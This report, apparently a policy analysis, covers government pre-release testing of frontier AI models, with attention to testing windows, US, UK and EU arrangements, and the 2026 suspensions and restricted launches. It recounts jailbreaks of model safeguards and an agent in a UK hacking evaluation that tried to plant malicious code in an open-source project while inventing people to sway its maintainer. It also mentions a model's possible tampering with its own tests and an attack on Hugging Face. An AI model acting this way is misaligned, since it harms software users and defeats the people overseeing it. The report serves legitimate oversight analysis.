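The evidence that longer testing windows reveal more problems is mostly indirect. Charnock and colleagues relied on existing literature and discussions with experts, and did not measure how many extra problems testers find in a fourth week. They also assumed a fixed number of staff, although a larger team could do some of the work faster. The Fable 5 test offers a small direct comparison, because the institute's attackers got further with about two more days than they had in their first few hours.

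### Why developers keep windows short

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the terms of access are rarely public, so companies seldom have to explain why a test lasted a week rather than a month. The main reasons for a test's length are fairly well known, though.

A long test can delay a launch, which is expensive when competitors are releasing models every few weeks. It also takes up the developer's staff time and adds to the risk of a leak. Charnock and colleagues think companies could manage most of these problems with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and one staff member assigned to deal with the evaluators.

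The best argument for a short testing window is that the model may change during a long one. Opus 4.5 changed little between the snapshot and the final version, which refused harmless requests somewhat less often and mentioned being tested somewhat more often. Anthropic saw no significant change in behaviour related to sabotage. GPT-6.2 Astra changed a lot, because OpenAI replaced an early version after SecureBio found a serious weakness in it.

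When a model changes late in development, some tests are worth repeating on the final version, but the chance of late changes is a poor reason to keep testers out until the last week. SecureBio had started testing early, so OpenAI had time to fix a weakness.

Developers' own safety staff are short of time too. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic disclosed that its staff used the model "under time pressure" to debug the software that was evaluating it, analyse the results and fix faults. A misaligned model could have used this access to make itself look safer or less capable. Anthropic thought the risk was low, partly because it had found no evidence that Opus 4.6 had coherent dangerous goals. That argument is somewhat circular, because a model that had tampered with its own tests might leave no such evidence. Outside testing would be a useful check, but only if the testers had enough time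 to avoid relying on the model in the same way.

### Access, compute and staff

In July 2026, some testers told reporters they were getting far less time before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* also describes two problems that make a short testing period even less useful.

Researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers, and the developer limits how many requests it accepts. The testers quickly reach that limit and cannot run large tests before launch, so a rate limit has the same effect as a shorter testing period. If a test needs 1,000 runs and the connection allows 100 a day, three days of access produce 300 runs. That many runs can rule out only misbehaviour that happens more than about 1% of the time.

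Testing is also getting more expensive, because harder tasks take models longer and use more computing power. New test material can be expensive too. Chris Canal, who heads the private evaluator EquiStamp, said his company had been asked to build a harder version of a hacking benchmark using serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, or 10% to 20% of CAISI's annual budget. CAISI may be able to get them for less, since specialists from the National Security Agency have helped with its tests before.

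Axios spoke mainly to private evaluators, so its account is only indirect evidence about governments. But both groups depend on developers in the same way. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said the windows were short and connections limited because companies give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side".

The institutes' size also limits testing, but it is probably not the main reason individual tests are so short. The UK institute has roughly 100 employees and has recruited leading specialists despite paying less than the private sector, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

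OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released at least 24 models by the wide count between January and early December 2026. Testing each for 20 business days would take 480 testing days, in a period with about 235 working days. By this rough calculation, the institute would need to run about two tests at a time on average. It would need to run slightly more than one if it tested only the 14 models in the narrow count, and more than four if it tested all 52 releases on the list.

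An organisation of 100 people seems able to run two tests at a time, although one test can involve separate teams for hacking, biology, safeguards and alignment, and those teams also have to develop new methods. Releases tend to come in clusters, which makes the busiest weeks much harder than average. But more staff would not have helped the institute test Sonnet 4.5 before 22 September, because it didn't yet have the model. CAISI has a much smaller budget and would probably run out of people sooner.

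### Testing earlier

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argues that evaluators should start during training, because a clever misaligned model could do harm while still inside the company. The July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out during a safety test, strongly supports this view. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now emerging during development, and that several practices for managing them have not kept up.

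Earlier access would also relieve the pressure before launch, since testers could adapt their tools to the model in advance and use the last few days to check what had changed. But companies would have to share models when they are most worried about leaks, and the results might go out of date. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing the model and the software around it, so they propose continuous monitoring. Chan thinks earlier testing would help but would not solve the underlying problem of containing a system much smarter than its testers.

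### Did the windows get shorter?

The UK institute had six to eight working days to test Opus 4.5 but only three to test Opus 4.6, a drop of at least half. CAISI had one week for each. The UK institute may have had less time for Sonnet 4.5 than for Opus 4.5, which would mean that its testing time grew before it shrank. Three models from one company, released within five months, are too few to establish a trend.

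METR's testing windows grew from about a week in late 2024 and early 2025 to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so they don't show a steady decline either. Outside testers of Gemini 1.5 Pro had "a number of weeks" with a version from February 2024, according to miclchen. If the UK institute was among them, as outsiders believed, it had more time with that model than with any of the three Claude models. But some of those weeks may have come after Google first let customers use the model.

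The testers who spoke to Axios reported a clear decline in testing time, and they would know about windows that nobody has published. But they want more time, so they have a reason to complain. Their accounts and the drop between the two Opus models make it likely that some windows shrank in 2026, but don't show how many did or how much the typical government window changed.

Selective disclosure could bias the record in either direction. Developers have more reason to publish a long testing window than a short one, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments. If companies mostly hid the shortest tests, the typical window would be shorter than the published ones. Testers have the opposite incentive, because a short window helps explain why their results are limited. The UK institute itself wrote the passage that mentions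 three working days, and Anthropic published it. The published government windows also cover only part of the institutes' work. For example, the UK institute's long work on OpenAI's safeguards has a starting month but no count of days.

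## What agreements and orders ask developers to submit

In the United States and Britain, developers usually decide whether a government gets a model before release and how long the testing can last. As far as the published terms show, no American or British arrangement requires a company to submit every new model. The European Union has binding powers, but it wrote them mainly for models already on the market.

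| Arrangement | Models covered | When the government gets access | Binding | Public terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024, later renegotiated | "major new models" in the 2024 version | before and after release | no (2024 version) | announcements only |
| US agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | not specified | before and after release | not stated | announcement only |
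| Executive Order 14409, June 2026, and the August framework | closed models above a classified level of hacking ability | up to 30 days before "trusted partners" | no | order only |
| British testing | not specified | before and after release | no | general statements only |
| EU AI Act | general-purpose models | mainly after release | yes | full text |

### The American agreements

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each one "establishes the framework" for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after public release. The institute also planned to do research with the companies and, with its British counterpart, to give them feedback on how to make their models safer.

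This wording gives companies a lot of discretion over which models to submit. A framework for access sets out how a company would hand over a model but doesn't commit it to handing over every one. The announcement also doesn't define "major", so OpenAI could reasonably have left out GPT-4.1, which it did not consider a frontier model. Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda are not legally binding.

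CAISI had renegotiated both older agreements by 5 May 2026, when it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said the renegotiated agreements reflected the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI Action Plan, but didn't say which terms had changed. Under the new agreements, CAISI "will conduct" evaluations before deployment. This wording is firmer than in 2024, but it describes CAISI's plans and doesn't commit a company to submitting a particular number of models.

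Six days later, the Commerce Department's link to the announcement led to an error message, and later to CAISI's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the department gave no explanation. The agreements presumably stayed in force, but the government had not disclosed their terms, and the announcement it removed was one of the few public descriptions of them.

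### Does an agreement show that a model was tested?

The record of the first two agreements suggests that not every model is tested before release. Between 29 August 2024 and 5 May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released 21 models in the wide count. Public statements name the American institute as a pre-release tester for eight of them (38%): o1, o3 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, and the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 from Anthropic. All eight were more capable than anything their developer had released before. The narrow count includes 16 models from the two companies in this period, which makes the share 50%.

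Both companies had an agreement the whole time, so treating the memoranda as proof of testing would give a count of 21 American tests, while the public evidence supports eight. The institute may have tested some of the other 13 models without anyone disclosing it, and it had early access to at least one of them, o1-preview.

An agreement can also lead to tests that come after a launch, such as CAISI's attack on ChatGPT agent.

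### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) on 2 June 2026. Most of the order concerns the defence of computer networks, but Section 3, which covers new AI models, gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to design a voluntary framework for developers.

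A "covered frontier model" is one whose hacking ability reaches a threshold set through the classified process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War.

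The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency lead the work. The commerce secretary has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, and the order doesn't mention CAISI. Four weeks earlier, NIST had described CAISI as the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing.

The threshold does not include biological capabilities. A model could give a novice more help with a biological weapon than any earlier model and still not be covered if it were only average at hacking. CAISI has tested models for biological risks under its own agreements, so the order would leave a gap in biological testing if it replaced those agreements instead of adding to them.

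In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Liu suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. The government would still make the final decision. Liu concedes that another assessor would take time and resources, and time is already the scarcest resource in most pre-release tests.

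Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, contrasts the classified process with the EU's public criteria for sorting AI by risk. Secrecy is reasonable here because a developer that knew the benchmark could train a model to score just below the threshold. But it also keeps outsiders from knowing which models are covered, so they can't work out what share of them the government tested.

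#### What the 30 days come before

Under the order, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". These organisations get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order sets no criteria for choosing them.

*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) and several other press accounts describe the 30 days as a period before public release. The difference matters for a model such as Claude Mythos Preview, which went to selected partners first. If partners got a model a month before the public, the government could get it two months before the public. The wide count dates a release to the first day outside customers have the model, so a test finished in those 30 days would count as pre-release.

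The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, so a developer that allowed the government three days would still comply. An unsigned draft gave the government 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Thirty calendar days include 20 to 22 weekdays, so the full period would roughly match the European standard of 20 business days.

#### What the order does about licensing

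Under the final clause of Section 3, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, permit or "preclearance" for developing or releasing a model. Officials therefore cannot use the section as a legal basis for requiring a licence, but they keep their powers under other laws. That same month, the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market temporarily.

The order also sets no penalty for a developer that declines to take part.

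### The framework of August 2026

Officials completed the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, and the White House confirmed this two days later. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) describes the framework as a set of cybersecurity tests that measure the hacking abilities of the most advanced American models. The White House official did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results.

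The White House then decided not to publish the framework, and it was still unpublished on 10 September. Many observers had expected to read it, because the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified didn't mean the administration would "broadcast" the details to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

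People who attended the White House briefing on 4 August, or heard about it, have described some of the framework's terms. One of them said officials had not clearly defined "state of the art" or "national security risk", the two conditions the framework uses to decide whether it covers a closed model (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Sources told Axios that the framework would probably leave out many companies with less advanced systems.

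Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible instead of early checkpoints. The government would then test nearly the same model that customers get, and wouldn't have to rely on the developer's assurance that the tested and released versions are similar. But a developer days from launch has little time to fix what the testers find, and a strong reason to avoid fixes that need more training.

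During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and "employees" would have limited access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the limit would reduce the risk that a dangerous model does harm inside the company before anyone outside has it, a risk most testing schemes don't address. It would also disrupt the developer's work, because staff would lose much of their access to their best model for up to a month. A company could limit that disruption by submitting the model late.

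#### Who was briefed

According to Forlini, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended the briefing. Nolan also lists Google. One of Nolan's sources said only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

Only participating companies will get the framework's details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that people in the industry worry that firms left out of the briefing won't volunteer for a review they know so little about. This worry seems reasonable, because the framework is supposed to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property protection, and a company would want to read those terms before handing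 over its most valuable asset. The order does let developers ask whether a model under development is covered, so a company without an invitation isn't shut out, but it would have to approach the government before seeing the rules.

Smaller developers also worry that if customers come to prefer models that seem "government-approved", companies that can't get a review will lose business to larger rivals that can.

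Critics of the secrecy disagree about what should replace it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored a bill to create more formal oversight, run by a civilian agency. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

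Thierer's charge goes further than the text of the order, which creates no licence and no penalty. The charge is more convincing in practice, because a company that has just watched the government pull a competitor's models may not feel free to refuse. According to Nolan, the companies at the briefing agreed to the arrangement. But they agreed only to a process, and nobody has published a list of the models that have gone through it.

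#### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a second voluntary commitment at the White House. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the accord's main steps: each company will set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to check them, and form a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also mentions protections against unintended access to computer systems.

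None of these steps involves giving a model to the government, so the accord adds nothing to the count of government tests. The auditor, which could be a private firm, would check the company's controls and could do so without testing a new model. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the signatories left open the possibility of making it law later.

### Who controls CAISI

Whoever directs CAISI can influence which models it tests and what the public hears about them. The White House became more involved in directing the centre during 2026. In April it removed the new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer describes Burns as a highly respected former Anthropic researcher and reports that some people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

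Around the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre, according to The Information's report, which Reuters relayed in October. The three senior CAISI officials whom the administration planned to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

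A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. That is plausible, since the June order divided the work among several agencies. But Cairncross was also reportedly among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing its reports in June.

Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously in November that CAISI officials reported informally to the White House. Critics in the story, which ABC News carried, feared that someone might alter or tone down the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. An informal arrangement makes such changes harder to detect, because there may be no record of who saw a draft and asked for them.

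The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about CAISI. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on risks, and it promised continued American leadership in the technology. It did not address whether the centre could still reach and publish conclusions the White House disliked.

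No public evidence shows that the White House has changed a finding. CAISI was never as independent as a court. It belongs to a department run by a political appointee, Lutnick, who used its 2025 report on DeepSeek to proclaim American dominance. The new arrangement puts it under different political appointees, who have more say over AI policy.

A test before release counts no matter who the testers report to. The greater risk to the count's accuracy is that officials choose which models to test for political reasons, or that a company doesn't mention a test because the White House doesn't want it disclosed.

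### Britain's debate about a legal duty

Britain has no law that requires developers to submit models to its institute. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July repeated the aim but didn't include an AI bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government would turn the voluntary testing agreements into legal obligations. Almost a year later, Narayan still described the testing to Parliament as voluntary.

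The case for a legal duty became stronger in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the White House wanted to review new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before the British institute tested them. Under a voluntary system, Britain has no legal answer to such a request, and a company that wants to please Washington can wait for the US review before giving the British institute access.

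But a British law might not have solved this problem. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies. If the British and American governments made conflicting demands, the companies could delay a model's British launch until they had satisfied the American government. The institute would then have a right to test a model that people elsewhere were already using.

Requiring companies by law to cooperate could also make the tests worse. A law could require access to a model, but it would be hard to write one that required as much help as OpenAI gave the institute with its safeguards in 2025. Companies might do only what the law specified, though those that cooperate least now would have to do more.

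A more modest law could leave testing voluntary but require developers to state at launch whether a government had tested the model, which body did so and for how long. This would remove most of the uncertainty in the count, and companies that now skip government testing unnoticed would have to disclose that.

### The EU's power to evaluate models

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these arrangements that lets a public body demand access to a general-purpose model. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, may evaluate a model if the developer's information isn't enough to assess compliance with the act. It may also evaluate one to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the act's panel of independent scientists. It can request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint outside experts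 to carry out the evaluation. If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

The act doesn't require a government test or approval before launch. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so the AI Office would have difficulty using this power on a model that a company was still preparing for release.

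The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This threshold is public, unlike the American one. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross it, so the Commission may at least know that the model is coming.

The AI Office did not run any of the confirmed tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and there is no public evidence that it has evaluated any model before launch. By early December 2026, it had held the power to evaluate models for only four months. The act also provides for evaluations when information is missing or a risk has come to light, so even an active AI Office might rarely test a model before release.

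## Releases that governments restricted, saw late or did not see

Under voluntary arrangements, companies and officials work out who gets which model and when. Four of those decisions led to public disputes in 2025 and 2026.

| Release | What happened | Government access before release | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | UK institute got the model only after launch | none known | Known untested |
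| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US order led Anthropic to suspend both after three days | UK institute and the US government | Confirmed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, summer 2026 | White House asked for a limited launch | White House preview | Reported |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic did not give the model to the UK institute | possibly an American body | Reported |

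### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without publishing any safety test results. Fortune reported that April that Google had given the UK institute earlier generations of Gemini, but Google didn't answer when the magazine asked about 2.5 Pro.

On 29 August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking a promise it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. According to PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, the companies that signed had agreed to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments help assess the risks of their models. Because this was a promise to disclose, a company that had shown a model to no government could have kept it by saying so.

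Google denied breaking the commitments. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, quotes its statement that its models undergo safety checks "including by U.K. AISI", and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". The statement doesn't give a date for the institute's checks, though many readers would assume they took place before launch. According to TIME, Google said it had shared the model with the institute only after the release on 25 March. TIME paraphrased Google instead of quoting it, but the admission was embarrassing for the company, so it is probably accurate.

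Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and within days made it available to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. Any harm the model could do to or through the public was possible from then on, whatever Google called the release. Google's best defence is that the March version was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, who runs the Gemini product, explained in April that such releases let the company collect feedback before the production launch, when it would publish its safety tests. By that reasoning, the institute could have tested the model after 25 March and still have been in time for the production launch.

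The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, name the government agencies that test each release, and give the exact dates of the tests. With that information for every model, nobody would need to estimate the share tested.

Google's model card mentioned only unnamed outside testers, which supported the grade "no public evidence". The answer to TIME changes the grade to "known untested". That answer covers only the British institute, so an American test is still possible, but Google had no testing agreement with CAISI until May 2026 and nobody has reported such a test. The new grade lowers the upper bound for Google from 100% to 89%, or 8 of its 9 releases.

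Google later said that it had worked with the institute since 2023 "to test our most capable models". That was true of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the institute tested after launch, so the statement does not establish that testing came before release.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on Tuesday 9 June 2026. It received an export-control directive from the US government at 5:21 p.m. that Friday. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government cited national security but gave no specifics in its letter.

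CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality. Read literally, the order also covered the British government's testers, who were still attacking Fable 5's safeguards when the model launched. It isn't publicly known whether they kept their access.

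#### What prompted the order

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 in a way that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration.

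If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and almost everything publicly known about the Amazon report comes from Anthropic. But Amazon and the government both had the report and could check the comparison. The government also lifted the controls after a fairly narrow fix, as one would expect if the problem was narrow.

#### What earlier testing had found

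The UK institute's red team had already found a jailbreak for the same safeguards within hours, though it worked reliably only for single questions. Anthropic disclosed in its launch announcement that the institute had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak, although it wrote in the system card that it expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

Private testers had also found narrow bypasses. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, got an older Claude model with very similar safeguards to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser. The company had developed its method on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. Participants in the public contest that produced no universal jailbreak had found two jailbreaks that each worked on only one task.

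Readers of the system card could therefore have known on 9 June that skilled attackers could sometimes get past the safeguards on particular tasks. Three days later, the government forced the model's withdrawal over what seems to have been another such case.

The US government had also taken part in the testing. Anthropic's statement of 12 June listed the government with the UK institute and several private groups that had attacked the safeguards for "thousands of hours in total". The company didn't name the American agency or describe its results, and the card's table of contents lists no section on American government tests.

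The government did not publish enough to show why the Amazon report changed its mind. The officials who issued the directive may not have been the ones who saw the test results. They may have decided that even a small gap in the safeguards was too risky, because without them the model was better at hacking than any other. Or they may have had information that they could not share.

Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading developers. That is probably true if the standard was to have no narrow jailbreaks, since Anthropic doubts that any company can currently prevent them all. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process with clear rules and technical evidence.

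#### The return

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as "a fragile truce".

Anthropic had meanwhile worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects forbidden requests. It blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests, which made the model less useful to ordinary users. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI had by then stopped publishing reports on American models, so the public has only Anthropic's account of CAISI's conclusions.

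The suspension doesn't change Fable 5's grade of "confirmed", because the model had a confirmed British test before its release on 9 June. If 1 July counted as the release date instead, CAISI's test of the new safeguards would be a second named test, and the grade would be the same.

As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised the government "expanded early access" to some future models and their safeguards. It also said it would provide computing power and assign technical staff to help government testers. The promise covers models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, so it would include roughly the same models as the narrow count and leave out most cheaper ones.

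### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

In June, the national cyber director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

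A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI had been working with the administration on the launch since before the Fable suspension, and the White House had been able to preview the model's capabilities. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted to be certain every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. He discussed this with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the day before the request became public, so some testing may have been unfinished at that point.

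OpenAI agreed to the request reluctantly. Altman told employees in a memo that a limited launch was "not our preferred long term model" and that he hoped for a wider one a couple of weeks later. OpenAI released the model more widely in July. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article on the two disputes, calls the earlier limited launch a "government-mandated preview".

Accounts differ on whether the government required the preview or only asked for it. In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the partners who get their strongest hacking models. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation is "voluntary". No law obliged OpenAI to limit the launch, so the official was formally right. But the request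 came within weeks of the directive against Anthropic, and OpenAI could reasonably have expected similar treatment if it refused.

#### Criticism from Trump's allies

David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, publicly attacked the restrictions. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* quotes his warning that the country would abandon the president's pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". After the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, Sacks argued that the rest of the world would not follow American rules and that the United States could lose the AI race by hampering itself with them.

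The argument has some merit. K3 matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, and the US government had no comparable way to delay it. But K3 did much worse than the best American models in the British and American hacking tests that month, and hacking was the reason for holding back GPT-5.6. A delay of a few weeks would not have let a Chinese rival catch up with a model that had a large lead in hacking.

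Investors and executives were more worried about unpredictability. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but told Axios that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Others welcomed the government's involvement. Setting fixed benchmarks that a model must meet would make the rules more predictable, but Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, pointed out that developers could get around them by training their models to do well on the benchmarks.

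GPT-5.6 keeps the grade "reported". The White House preview makes it more likely that some government body examined the model before any customer had it, but the reports don't name a testing body or describe a test. The wide count also dates the release to the day the approved partners got the model. If CAISI or another agency did most of its testing between the limited launch and the wider one, that testing came after the release by this definition, even though most people couldn't use GPT-5.6 yet.

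### Mythos 5.1 and the British institute

The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September 2026. Eight days later, Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, relayed a Financial Times story that Anthropic had bypassed the institute for the first time and given the model only to American testers. The British government did not dispute this. The Cabinet Office said the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

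The institute also missed the chance to examine Fable 5.1 in advance, the version that anyone could use.

Neither side gave a reason. The reason may be that Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations and was still working with the US government to widen access, although Ticong notes that the institute had tested Mythos 5, which was also restricted to selected American organisations.

The institute's recent experience with Mythos 5 may have contributed. In August it disclosed that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking evaluation. Seventeen of the actions involved Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no harm. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access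 and turned off the cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect ordinary use. Anthropic responded by pausing some external cyber evaluations.

Such a pause could explain why the institute did no hacking tests on Mythos 5.1, but not why it did no alignment tests. The institute ran alignment tests in a simulation on GPT-6 Astra, which was released two days later, so it clearly had staff available, and American policy did not prevent every company from working with it.

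The institute was unusually well placed to check whether Mythos 5.1 behaved better than Mythos 5. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in a simulation, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, but cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. In the new model's system card, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", partly because of the recent incidents. The institute had uncovered some of those incidents, but it could not check the reported improvement or the new risk estimate before the launch.

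Trajectory Labs, a private tester, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards with more than 6,500 requests. It could not get a complete working attack from the model alone, but produced four with the help of a weaker model. The test is useful evidence about the safeguards, but not about whether Fable 5.1 would attack outsiders on its own initiative, as Mythos 5 had done.

### The White House request and its reversal

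On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

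There is a case for giving American defenders access first. A model that can find unknown flaws in important networks endangers them as soon as it leaks, and every additional tester makes a leak slightly more likely. Going first lets American defenders fix their own systems before more people have access. But the British tests were already short, and if an American review used up the last weeks before a launch, the institute might have no time to test at all. Ruberry (2026) writes in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the Mythos 5.1 decision had already raised fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models.

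The order of the reports doesn't establish whether the White House's request led to Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1. Politico published its story more than three weeks after the model's launch, and it isn't clear when the White House first made the request. If it had done so by the start of September, OpenAI apparently either got an exception for GPT-6 Astra or had shared the model earlier.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already dropped the policy. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) interprets this as a softer American position on international safety work. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, by then Britain's AI minister, confirmed that the institute would continue to test models before release. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan had lobbied for the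 reversal.

Narayan was "very confident" of access to the latest models but would not promise that it was permanent. The minister told Bloomberg that a country relying on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

#### Did British testing resume?

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra includes the institute's alignment tests. The card is dated 17 November, 37 days after the Telegraph's report.

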